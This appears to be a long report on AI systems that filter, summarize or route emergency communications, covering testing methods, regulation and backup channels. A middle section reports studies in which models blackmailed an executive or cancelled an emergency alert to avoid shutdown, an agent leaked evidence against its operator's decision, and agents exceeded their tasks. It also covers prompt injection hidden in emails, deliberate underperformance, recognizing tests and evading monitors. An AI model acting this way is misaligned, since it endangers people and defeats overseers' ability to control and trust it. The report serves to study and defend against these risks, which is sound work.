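AI could probably have caught some of these failures sooner. In 2014, software that read every minor alarm might have detected that thousands of them concerned 911 calls that hadn't connected. At Optus, it could have linked complaints from customers in different states within minutes. Neither job requires a very advanced model, and TCS did something similar by counting. An AI call handler would have helped less, because the missing calls never reached the call center. It could have detected an unusual lack of calls, but that might have taken hours in a rural center that gets few calls.

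For public warnings, an AI check could compare the text of an alert with the map. It should flag a warning about one fire addressed to 10 million people, or a drill recording that includes "this is not a drill." The check would have to examine what the federal system received, since the map on the official's screen in Los Angeles was correct. It would also need a strict time limit, because any check that holds back doubtful alerts will sometimes hold back a real one.

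## Could an AI system weaken a response on purpose?

Nobody meant to cut off the emergency calls in Colorado, Britain or Australia. A person who controlled a mediator could cause similar losses deliberately, and so in principle could an AI model with aims of its own. Either could also choose which messages to lose. For this to weaken a response to a crisis, six conditions would have to hold at the same time:

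1. Access: the mediator handles messages that the response depends on, and can hide, delay or change them.
2. Reach: it does this for enough people to matter.
3. Recognition: it can tell that a crisis is under way and which messages concern it.
4. Similar behavior: its copies act alike, so one doesn't pass on what another holds back.
5. Concealment: nobody finds out until it is too late to switch to another channel.
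6. A reason: someone has instructed the system to do it, or the system has a motive of its own.

The first two already hold for ordinary messages but mostly don't for official alerts. A hostile mail assistant could not have stopped the 1:14 a.m. phone warning on the Guadalupe, because cell broadcast doesn't pass through mail software, but it could have hidden the email the weather office sent to its partners at 2:45.

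Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions gives an unreliable estimate, because one event can satisfy several of them at once. Six independent conditions with an even chance each would all hold about 1.6 percent of the time (0.5 to the sixth power). But a company that puts one model into everyone's mail program supplies access, reach and similar behavior in a single step. Counting those three as one condition raises the figure to about 6 percent. Both figures are invented, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on how the conditions are counted. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also object to multiplying factors like these, because different routes to harm need different things. For instance, a person who misuses a mediator supplies the reason and much of the judgment, so the AI needs little ability of its own.

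### People who misuse a mediator

The company that runs a mail program is in the best position to misuse it, but it would rarely want its customers to miss a flood warning. It might have a narrower motive, such as hiding news of its own failure or putting pressure on a government, as whistleblowers alleged Facebook did in Australia. As that case shows, employees may expose such a scheme. A company that relies on people to hide messages has to instruct several of them, whereas changing a model's instructions may take only one person, which leaves fewer potential witnesses.

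A government can force the company to act. WeChat arguably met all six conditions in early 2020, when it blocked messages about the new virus. It recognized the messages using keyword lists, which are much cruder than a language model, and blocked them under pressure from the state. How much harm this did remains unknown.

A language model might follow censorship orders less reliably than a keyword filter. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which an AI agent called Atlas brought evidence to a fictional chief executive, who decided to proceed anyway. Atlas said it respected the decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it. A model ordered to suppress warnings during a crisis might leak them in the same way. But this is only one simulation, and a determined operator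 could probably find or train a model that complied.

An insider, such as an engineer who can edit a filter's rules, may be able to weaken a response without having the authority to do so. The engineer would have to get the change past colleagues, and it would leave a record that others could check. Review can fail, as it did in AT&T's 2024 outage, which began with equipment that no colleague had reviewed. That mistake was obvious within minutes, but a rule that hid a few messages could last much longer. There seems to be no public case of an insider using an AI assistant to hide emergency messages, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the insider would have tried to keep it hidden.

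Outsiders can also try to manipulate someone's AI assistant by planting an instruction in an email to that person. This attack, known as prompt injection, can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can confuse the two. Boero interviewed five security experts in October for *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (2026) and reported that even the best models cannot yet fend off the attack.

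Criminals already manipulate AI assistants by hiding instructions in emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one such email, analyzed by the security company Barracuda, that looked like ordinary internal mail and came from a public-sector address. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could make their assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. In another case, an invoice contained instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's bank details. Barracuda did not give a figure for how common the campaign was, and the attackers in these examples wanted money and were not trying to disrupt an emergency response.

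Even so, false urgency could do damage on the night of a flood. An emergency coordinator who wakes at 5:30 and reads an AI briefing first could lose ten minutes to a task the AI made up and put at the top.

An outsider will find it harder to affect a whole valley. The attacker would have to email many inboxes at the right moment, and spam filters are built to catch bulk mail from strangers. Different assistants may also react differently to the same text, and the planted instruction stays in the email, where an investigator can find it. A single office is a more realistic target, and it may be the only one the attacker needs if it is a chokepoint. Barracuda recommends that software treat outside content strictly as data and that a person approve payments and changes to supplier details. An emergency office could require the same approval before an assistant closes a request for help.

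### An AI with aims of its own

The closest thing to a direct test put an AI system in charge of screening a company's emergency alerts and let it cancel any that seemed unimportant. In the scenario, according to a LawAI commentary, an executive was trapped in a server room as the oxygen ran low, and the automatic call for help had to pass through the AI. The executive had planned to replace the model. Several models canceled the alert, according to FOX 5 New York's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*.

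The people and the server room were fictional. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which describes the experiments, calls this setting more extreme and artificial than its others. In the main experiments, 16 models from several developers each oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. With one version of the instructions, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80.

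Some models behaved harmfully when they were threatened with replacement, even without a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans. Some also did so when there was a conflict but no threat. No model misbehaved when both were absent. The experiments show that a model can acquire a motive for harm from an ordinary office email. Because the researchers deliberately closed off the harmless ways of reaching the goal, such as appealing to other executives, the experiments don't show how often a model would act on that motive if it had other options.

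A mail assistant has no such motive in a flood. It is most likely to have one in a crisis about the AI itself. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous fault in a model and emails its customers to tell them to switch the model off, but the same model sorts their mail. The model then has a stake in whether the message reaches them. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, though it would be easy to put a recall notice for the model into an ordinary inbox and check how the model sorts it.

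There is some wider evidence of bad intentions in AI models, but it is limited. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of eight worrying properties, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They graded the evidence for both loss of control and strategic deception "weakly plausible," which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior outside a laboratory. The review also has two opposing biases. It favored influential studies, which tend to have striking results, but it covered models only up to mid-2025, and today's are much more capable.

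By the end of 2025, tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had found that models could sometimes underperform deliberately when told to, but AISI had no evidence of them attempting this spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, reported in August, in which AI agents in a security test took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. The institute had given the agents internet access, and the problem arose in a small number of runs. It was one of several such incidents across the industry. Hiding a neighbor's warning would be a different kind of misbehavior, but we can no longer safely assume that models exceed their instructions only in fictional scenarios.

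### Recognizing the crisis and acting alike

Recognizing a crisis is the easiest condition to meet, since a model that can summarize a flood warning can presumably also recognize one. Telling a real flood from a drill is harder. This matters because a system that behaved well only in drills would still pass its tests. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude to assess whether it was in a test, it misbehaved more often when it concluded that the situation was real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the ability to distinguish tests from real use as part of the growing evidence of deceptive capabilities.

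Uuk and colleagues seem to disagree. They rated situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible." But stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible," so the rating isn't strong evidence. The rating also concerns older models.

Copies of one model can act alike without communicating, because they tend to respond in similar ways to similar text. But they don't always act alike. If ten neighbors' assistants acted independently and each hid a warning as often as GPT-4.1 tried blackmail, all ten would hide it only about 11 percent of the time, the same as for the ten censored posts in the earlier example. At Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate, all ten would hide it 66 percent of the time.

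Real assistants would probably be less consistent than this, because neighbors' inboxes differ far more than repeated runs of one experiment do. Assistants from different developers would also behave differently. In the blackmail test, GPT-4o's rate was 15 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's was zero until the researchers added to its instructions.

### Staying hidden for long enough

A mediator can hide a message from its recipient without being skilled at deception, because the recipient has no reason to be suspicious. Hiding the act from someone who checks the system's records is harder. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, Rein (2026) argues that current models still seem fairly bad at this. In recent incidents, including some in which AI systems hacked other companies, the systems left plenty of evidence in logs and in their written reasoning.

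In an incident at OpenAI that Rein links to, monitoring software flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, but the run did not end until two and a half hours later. That response may be fast enough for many kinds of misbehavior, but the first warning on the Guadalupe gave people at Hunt at most 106 minutes.

Those agents also had someone watching them. On a private phone, there may be nobody to compare the messages that arrive with the ones a mail assistant shows the user, so an assistant that hides messages clumsily could go undetected for longer there than a skillful one at a company with good monitoring.

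The advantage that monitors now have is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute on December 2, defines an AI agent as monitorable to the extent that people can catch it doing something undesirable. In the report's tests of new models, many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The report mainly covers agents that carry out long tasks, which are more like an assistant running someone's inbox than a spam filter. For now, concealment from an attentive operator is probably the hardest condition for an AI to meet, but it would be unwise to rely on that for long.

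### Losing control without anyone taking it

Most writing on loss of control of AI is about whether people could still direct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, and says current AI is not capable enough for them to happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is too little evidence to tell whether the capabilities and inclinations of today's models would develop into such a risk.

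Hiding one flood warning is far less severe than these scenarios. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees of loss of control. The mildest, "deviation," causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and would usually include a single suppressed warning. Suppressing warnings across a whole country during a pandemic might count as "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, to reduce the risk of all three. The models in the alert test could do harm because the designers had allowed them to cancel a call for help.

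*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) starts from people rather than machines and defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Disruption alone can make people lose this control, even if no AI gains any. A town that receives no flood warnings can still decide and act, but it can no longer sense the danger, so it has lost control of its evacuation.

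Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and governments drift away from what people want as AI disrupts them step by step. This can happen without anyone plotting it. AI assistants fit the pattern. Each person who stops reading their own inbox may be making a sensible choice, but a town full of people who do this loses a habit it would need if the assistants failed.

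Some people make the bolder argument that AI systems with only human-level skills could overpower humanity if enough of them worked together. Critics usually reply that the systems would still need factories, materials, long testing and many human helpers, all of which are hard to arrange in secret. Interfering with messages would require none of these, so it could be among the first things such systems were able to do. It could delay the people trying to prevent a takeover, even though it would not be a takeover itself.

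Sienicki and Sienicki treat this kind of delay as one path from a local failure to a global catastrophe. They point out that a society can keep its equipment, experts and knowledge but still lose the ability to bring them together. A communications breakdown can also slow repair crews, which prolongs the breakdown, as happened to Rogers' engineers on a small scale in 2022.

They also acknowledge that local coordination may survive when wider arrangements fail, and that even a civilization-scale disaster need not be permanent. They offer no probability. Their most practical point is that safeguards that depend on the same communications can fail from the same cause.

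### Four exercises at RAND

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that show how officials might reason in a crisis caused by an AI. Current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior national security advisers in a scenario RAND called Robot Insurgency. In the first half, a massive cyberattack by an unknown attacker hit vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide, for unknown reasons.

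The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, the players saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players might want China in a coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. A government can hardly prepare to confront China while working closely with it, so the players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of military communications.

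This suggests that a hostile mediator could weaken a response without silencing anyone. If it kept the advisers unsure about the attacker, they might put off the most important decisions or choose the wrong ally.

All four groups proposed responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Players in only one group pointed out that an AI like this would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary channels unreliable, and they asked for secure ones. The other groups may have run out of time, but it is easy to believe that experienced people would assume their phones were reliable.

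Players in two groups wanted messages to the public prepared in advance, but they disagreed about what civilians should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In every exercise, some players wanted AI to help defend against such attacks. That may well be necessary, but the defenders would need a way to check the information they got from their own AI.

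The exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is. They record the views of about 50 players, seven of them current or former top officials, on a story that RAND wrote around loss of control. An expert also briefed the players and answered their questions, so they never had to work from a secretly altered briefing. In a future run, researchers could give some groups an AI summary with one important fact missing and see whether anyone asks for the original.

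Real officials might never hold the meeting. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no shared framework for analyzing loss of control incidents and no clear thresholds for when one should trigger an emergency response.

### Reasons for doubt

Competition between providers makes it harder to keep lost messages hidden. Suppose a street has 20 households, ten on each of two mail services, and one service hides a flood warning from all its customers. There are then 100 pairs of households in which one got the warning and the other didn't. If each pair has a 2 percent chance of talking in the hour before the flood, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of these pairs talks. That chance drops to 32 percent if the service hiding the warning has 19 of the 20 households, and to zero if it has all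 20, because nobody on the street has the warning to pass on.

Competition helps only to the extent that neighbors use different systems, but a few companies supply most mail software and many of the models behind it. Competition also protects less against planted instructions, because an outsider can send them to customers of every service.

The example also depends on people talking directly, which is the best protection when they are awake and close together. But many people who have to work together in a crisis are in different places, as the forecasters and the sheriff's office were on the night of the Guadalupe flood.

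Anyone who suppresses messages has to trade effect against concealment, because each hidden message is another chance for someone to notice. If each hidden warning carries a 5 percent risk of exposure, the chance of hiding 20 without being caught is about 36 percent. That risk is a good reason not to attempt a long campaign, but it offers less protection against suppression on a single night, when discovery the next morning comes too late for the people who needed the warning. A company with customers to lose would still fear being discovered, but a hostile government might not, and neither might an AI that expected to be shut down anyway.

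Losing a few people can stop a large group, as Granovetter's crowd example shows. To exploit this and avoid this trade-off, a suppressor would have to know whose absence mattered, and nobody has a list of people's thresholds. Chokepoints such as a sheriff's office are much easier to identify, which is a reason to protect them first.

Finally, AI mediators do a lot of good by removing junk that can bury warnings, translating for people who couldn't otherwise read them, and handling routine calls so dispatchers can deal with emergencies. Suppose people overlook 5 percent of real warnings in an unfiltered inbox, and a filter cuts that to 1 percent. Even if deliberate suppression would hide every warning, the filter does more harm than good only if the chance of suppression in a given crisis is above about 4 percent. Based on evidence from 2025 and 2026, the chance in an ordinary flood is probably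 far lower.

That comparison somewhat overstates the case for the filter. The people who overlook a warning in a crowded inbox are scattered, so a neighbor can often pass it on, whereas suppression would hit all of a filter's users at once. The break-even point is therefore below 4 percent, perhaps well below. A county can keep most of the benefit and avoid most of that danger by sending its warnings through at least one channel that the filter can't affect.

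## How can channels that use AI be made to show their failures?

When a phone mast loses its link to the network behind it, switching off is the most useful thing it can do, because phones that lose their signal then search for another company's mast to carry an emergency call. Engineers call the shutdown "wilting" and the phones' move to another mast "camping on." During the 2022 Rogers outage, many phones never searched for another mast because Rogers' masts kept transmitting. Since the Optus failure, an Australian industry code has required phone companies to supply equipment so that the University of Technology Sydney can test both behaviors, according to the regulator, ACMA (2025).

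When a mobile mast loses its link to the core network, it can "wilt", or stop transmitting, so that the failure is visible and phones can look for another network. AI mediators can sometimes make their failures visible too. For example, a mail program can show the ordinary inbox when its summary tool crashes. But a mast can easily detect a lost link, whereas a filter that hides one flood warning in fifty has no similar sign that anything is wrong. Either someone has to check for missing warnings, or designers have to build the channel so that its users notice the loss.

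### How many test messages are enough?

The simplest way to find failures is to send test messages and count how many arrive. If a filter loses 2 percent of messages at random, the chance that all n test messages arrive is 0.98 to the power n. For 149 tests that is 4.9 percent, so the tester has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one loss. A county that sends 20 tests has only a one-in-three chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed for a 95 percent chance is 3 divided by the loss rate, so a filter that loses one message in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests.

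Checking 149 emails takes far more work than sending them, because a warning can arrive and still be useless. The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as a pass. For example, the first screen the recipient sees might have to show where the danger is, what to do and by when.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the messages that matter. Suppose 4 percent of a town's messages come from strangers, and the filter loses half of those and nothing else. The overall loss is still 2 percent. If the county sends all 149 tests from an address that residents have saved, every one arrives and the filter looks perfect. Five tests from unknown addresses would have a 97 percent chance of exposing the loss. Varying the sender, wording and language is therefore better than sending more of the same. But testers can only vary what they think of, and probably nobody would have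 thought to try an old Samsung phone in a place where only Vodafone had coverage.

Losses can also cluster. If a filter fails completely on 2 percent of days, 149 tests sent on a single day have a 2 percent chance of catching it. Spreading those tests over five months, at one a day, brings the chance back to 95 percent. Neither schedule would catch a filter that fails only under the heavy traffic of a flood.

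The method fails if the mediator can recognize tests. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. If a mediator spots 90 percent of tests and lets them all through, the loss rate among tests drops from 2 to 0.2 percent, and 149 tests have only a 26 percent chance of detecting a loss. If it spots every test, no number of tests will detect one. This can happen without a hostile AI, since an ordinary ranking tool may treat a message differently because its subject line contains the word "test."

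Testers can disguise their messages by reusing old warnings and sending them from ordinary accounts. But a convincing fake flood warning is dangerous if someone forwards it, so the most realistic tests have to stay in accounts the testers control. A mediator that considers a user's history may also treat those accounts differently from other people's.

### Checking real messages instead

Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring cars on real roads. The equivalent for messages is to check afterwards what happened to real ones, as TCS did with 911 calls in the 2014 outage.

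A county could recruit 149 volunteers whose phones report whether each official warning appeared on screen. If a mail filter hides a warning from 2 percent of residents at random, the panel has a 95 percent chance of including someone who missed it. Because the panel tracks real warnings, the filter can't pass by detecting a test. If the reports arrive within minutes, the county can still send the warning another way.

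A panel like this needs records that the mediator's supplier doesn't control. The sender's office would keep a fingerprint of each message, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Separate software on the phone would record which fingerprints appeared and where. An outside body could then compare the two lists without reading the messages. But to check a summary, it would also need the summary's text, because a summary's fingerprint never matches that of the original message.

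The need for outside records came up in crisis exercises that RAND Europe and its partners ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governments couldn't assess the model themselves and depended on what its developer chose to share. A government would be in much the same position if it asked a mail company how many flood warnings its filter had hidden.

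Australia's outage registers are a modest example of opening such records. Phone companies must present the information in a consistent way so that outsiders can analyze trends, according to ACMA's *Telcos required to publish outage registers from 30 June* (2026). But the companies write the entries themselves and can list only the outages they know about.

The main drawback is the risk to privacy. A list of who received which message and when can reveal a lot even without the text, which is a reason to use volunteers and record only official warnings. Neighbors' messages to one another would then go unchecked. Records also don't help if nobody looks at them in time, as happened with Intrado's thousands of low-ranked alarms in 2014.

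### The original, one tap away

Most summary tools already keep the original message easy to reach. Equivocation, a measure from information theory that Abbaschian uses, helps explain why this matters. It is the uncertainty about what was sent that remains after someone has read what arrived. If a summary drops a deadline that was equally likely to be any of four times, the equivocation is two bits (the base-2 logarithm of 4). No later person or tool can work out the missing time from the summary alone, but anyone who opens the original can read it.

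Few people may open the original, but this matters less for a group than for any one person in it, because those who do may tell the others. If each household on a street of 20 has a one-in-ten chance of opening it, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will. Offering the original takes a little screen space and a few seconds of reading.

This safeguard doesn't help when a filter has moved the original to a folder nobody opens, or when the reader can't understand the original without the AI's translation. For official warnings, a better design would have ordinary software copy the place, the instruction and the deadline into the summary word for word. A similar step preserved most of users' standing instructions in the tests of long AI conversations.

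### Official alerts that skip the queue

A mail or messaging app could also show official warnings in full at the top, without ranking or shortening them. The agency would sign each warning with a digital key, and the app would check the signature. Phone alerts sent by cell broadcast already work roughly like this. Australia has been building a national version, AusAlert, and a technical standard that covers it took effect on June 30, 2026, according to CAICT's *Australia* (2026). No equivalent seems to exist for the weather office's email to its partners.

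Someone would have to decide which agencies get a key and cancel stolen keys quickly. Anyone with a stolen key could put a false warning at the top of every inbox, past the filters that would normally block it. A signature also proves only who sent a message, and a message from the right agency can still be wrong, as Hawaii's missile alert was.

Overuse is probably the more likely failure. If every road closure notice skips the queue, people will learn to dismiss these messages. The arrangement also doesn't help the manager of a riverside inn, who has no key but may see the water first.

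### Receipts that only a person can give

An automatic reply shows that a machine has the message, but someone asking for a boat needs to know whether a person has accepted the request. Software could show these as separate steps, such as "delivered," "read by an assistant" and "accepted by" a named person, and let only staff mark the last one. Air traffic control has a strict form of confirmation, in which pilots repeat an instruction aloud so that the controller can catch a mistake.

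Under the European Union's AI Act, people who interact with an AI system such as a chatbot must know that they are doing so, according to *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024) by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). That should stop a chatbot from passing as a dispatcher, but the disclosure doesn't show the caller whether any dispatcher has seen the request.

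If each receipt takes 30 seconds of staff time, 100 receipts take 50 minutes, which is a lot in a room with two dispatchers. It makes sense to send them only for messages that ask someone to act. Senders also need to know what to do if no receipt arrives, such as phoning another number after five minutes. Otherwise, people who have learned to expect a receipt may wait, as the generals do in the coordinated attack problem.

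Receipts fail if a tired dispatcher clicks "accept" without reading, or if an assistant can click for its owner. A quiz about the message won't stop the assistant, because an AI would probably pass it more often than a tired person would. The system's permissions have to prevent this, for example by requiring a button press on a separate device that the assistant can't operate. For the most urgent requests, few channels work better than a short phone call between people who know each other. Abbaschian cites earlier research which found that people work hardest to understand each other when an exchange most resembles talking face to face.

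### A person on the line

Any AI system that answers a phone could let the caller reach a human by pressing a key or saying a word. The telephone equipment should make the transfer without the AI first assessing whether the request is reasonable. The equipment could also transfer callers who go silent or who ring back within a few minutes, since people in trouble can't always speak clearly or remember which key to press. The 911 agency in New Orleans says its tool has safeguards for reaching a person.

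On a quiet night, letting callers ask for a person may add little work for staff. If a center gets 60 non-emergency calls an hour and AI handles 24 of them, staff take 36. If one in six of the AI's callers asks for a person, staff take 40. During a storm, there may be nobody free to take a transfer. The New Orleans tool is used only when all call-takers are busy, so asking for a human there presumably means joining the queue. A center could publish how long callers wait after asking, which would show whether they can reach a person when it is busiest.

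### Different suppliers, same model

Using different suppliers limits the damage one fault can do, but the benefit depends on how the links are arranged. If a message has to pass through three AI systems in a row and each independently loses 2 percent of messages, about 6 percent never arrive. Buying the three systems from different companies doesn't lower that figure. Three copies of one model could even lose fewer messages overall, because they would tend to fail on the same ones. However, a different system in the chain may catch an error the previous one made. The larger gain comes from sending the same message by two separate routes.

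Suppose two mail services each hide 2 percent of warnings. If their mistakes are unrelated, both hide the same warning 0.04 percent of the time. But if both use the same model, and half of each service's mistakes come from wording that the model misreads, they make those mistakes on the same warnings, and both hide the same warning about 1 percent of the time. Sending each warning through both services then cuts the share lost by about half, instead of to a fiftieth as it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

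To detect the difference, a tester has to send the same messages through both products and count how often both lose the same one, because each product tested alone loses 2 percent in either case. If both lose the same message 1 percent of the time, the tester needs to send about 300 messages through both to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a joint loss at least once.

Even products with different models may share a cloud provider, as ChatGPT and Claude both relied on Cloudflare in 2025. The models may also share some blind spots, since developers train them on much of the same text.

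Under American 911 rules, companies that certify to the standard for older telephone circuits must audit those circuits every year, tag each one, and make sure that no single piece of equipment can bring them all down (FCC, *Small Entity Compliance Guide*, 2026). An emergency office could similarly tag each AI product it buys with its model and hosting company, and require suppliers to report changes. This would mean more contracts and training, which a small county may not be able to afford. The tags can also go out of date after a merger or a software update.

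### What the European Union requires

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to evaluate and classify emergency calls, send out emergency services or decide who gets them first. EENA describes the main duties that follow as fairly light and often already in place. They include risk management, suitable data, human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring after the system goes on sale. The Act also requires organizations using such a system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which could give a call center its own evidence if something goes wrong.

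The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would classify software as high-risk if it monitors waiting calls and alerts a call-taker to life-threatening ones, even though the call-taker makes the decision. Software that monitors a call for signs of a medical emergency, as Copenhagen's did, would also be high-risk. Software that transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords would not be, because it doesn't classify the call. The Commission would also exclude software that carries emergency calls across the network, saying that such software "is not inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes."

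The evidence makes this line hard to defend. A wrong word in a transcript can send an ambulance to the wrong street, and network faults caused both the 2014 outage and the Optus failure. The guidelines are not final.

The high-risk rules for emergency calls start on December 2, 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Systems already in use before the start date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A city that installed a call-sorting system this year could therefore run it for more than three years before the rules apply.

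### What the United States requires

The FCC first set reliability rules for 911 networks in 2013, after a 2012 windstorm completely cut off four call centers in northern Virginia. It replaced those rules in June 2026 because large outages had become more common and often began in newer, internet-based equipment that the old rules didn't cover (FCC, *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026).

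The new rules cover more of the companies that carry, convert and route 911 calls. These companies must take reasonable measures to keep the service reliable, and can show that they have by meeting standards for separate routes, backup power and automatic alarms. In 2025 the FCC proposed routes that would eliminate all single points of failure on internet-based networks, but in the final version it asks companies to "reasonably mitigate the risks" of them. The FCC ended yearly certification in August 2026. The first certifications under the new rules are due 18 months after a notice that must wait for approval from the White House budget office.

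The rules exclude the call centers, so they probably also exclude any AI a center uses to answer or sort calls. If a covered company used AI to choose which center gets a call, it would have to keep that AI powered, monitored and backed up. The standards don't cover whether the AI chooses the right center, although the general duty to take reasonable measures might.

The June order did not change the separate outage-reporting rules. If a mail program buried a flood warning, that would probably still not count as an outage under the FCC's definition.

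### What Australia requires

Australia's rules have changed fastest. The law that established the Triple Zero Custodian took effect on October 31, 2025, six weeks after the Optus failure, and raised the maximum penalty for breaking the emergency call rules (Triple Zero Custodian, 2026). It also lets ACMA order companies to hand over information or take action on emergency calls, and lets the Custodian request such orders (Australian Parliament, 2025). Since November 1, 2025, phone companies have had to share outage details with emergency services and ACMA in real time (The Nightly, *Anika Wells warns Optus, Telstra, TPG Telecom to comply with new rules*). Emergency calls must also connect through other masts when a network fails.

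Other ACMA rules require companies to tell customers why a major outage happened and when service should return, and to issue plans to prevent another, according to News Of The Area's *Is it down?*. More changes may follow, as ACMA is reviewing responses to a proposal on phones that can't reach Triple Zero and the government is reviewing the whole law.

These duties would apply to a phone company that used AI to carry emergency calls. They cover whether the call connects, whether the phone works and whether people hear about an outage, but none seems to cover whether an AI system understood the caller.

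### The gap around private inboxes

The table applies these rules to five kinds of AI system. Several entries are inferences, because the American and Australian rules don't seem to address AI mediators directly.

| What the AI does | EU high-risk rules | US 911 reliability rules | Australian emergency call rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls or prompts the call-taker | Covered from December 2027 | Not covered inside a call center | No specific duty |
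| Transcribes emergency calls | Not covered, under the draft guidelines | Not covered inside a call center | No specific duty |
| Answers a non-emergency line | Unclear; perhaps covered if it picks out emergencies | Not covered inside a call center | Probably not covered |
| Routes emergency calls through a network | Not covered, under the draft guidelines | Covered for backup, power and alarms | Covered for connection, testing and outages |
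| Filters, ranks or summarizes private messages | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row includes the mediators that most people use every day. The EU's draft guidelines treat emergency calls as contact between a person and an official call center, so they don't cover a text telling a neighbor to get out. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind mail assistants, but those rules don't require a mail program to show anyone a warning. In all three places, if a company's filter hid a county's flood email, the company apparently wouldn't have to tell the county under these rules.

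Lawmakers could close part of this gap without regulating private mail in general. They could require a company to tell the issuing agency within two hours of discovering that its software has hidden or altered an official warning for a large number of users. American phone companies already have the same limit for reporting outages. Like the outage rules, this requirement would apply only to failures the company had discovered. The county's 149 volunteers could find some of the others and report them to the company.

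## Which channels must work without AI?

Even a well-tested mediator will sometimes lose a warning, and during a flood nobody has time to find out why. A town therefore needs a way to send its most important messages even if every AI system in the area stops or misbehaves. These few messages are reports of danger, orders to responders, warnings to everyone, and corrections to any of these.

People who use a channel that works without AI can still use AI for other parts of the task. An official might have AI draft a warning and then read it out over the radio. The radio is a good backup as long as the official could also have written the warning without AI.

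### What can two channels share?

An independent channel shares no critical equipment, software, operator or AI model with the one it backs up. Shared parts are easy to miss, so it helps to check six layers one at a time.

- Power: When an earthquake struck Colombia on August 10, 2026, cellular and Wi-Fi networks went down at once near one hilltop radio site. The site's repeaters, which relay radio signals over long distances, failed too, because the switch to the backup generator didn't work. According to ARRL's *Colombian Amateurs Help in Earthquake Response; Clear Frequencies Requested* (2026), volunteers who happened to be there restored them within 15 minutes.
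- Network: A line that an emergency office buys from one phone company may run through another company's equipment, as Sledjeski and Bristow (2025), in *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment*, warn. Their paper is for MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization.
- Software: In October 2026, the Japanese phone company SoftBank suspended earthquake and tsunami alerts to fix flaws involving PHP, a programming language. Radar Digital's *SoftBank suspends emergency alerts in Japan due to PHP flaws* reports that this also affected its Y!mobile and LINEMO brands. A family with a phone from each brand would have had no backup.
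- AI model: A county might translate its text messages with one product and its radio announcements with another. If both use the same model, they may get the same word wrong. AI has also reached phone networks, since Archie (2026), in *How cellphone carriers prepare for hurricane season with AI, drones and 'cows'*, reports that phone companies use it to prepare for storms. An emergency office could ask its phone company whether calls would still connect if that AI failed.
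- Operator: In Kerr County, phone calls and radio requests reached the same two dispatchers, so a second channel to that room could not have relieved them.
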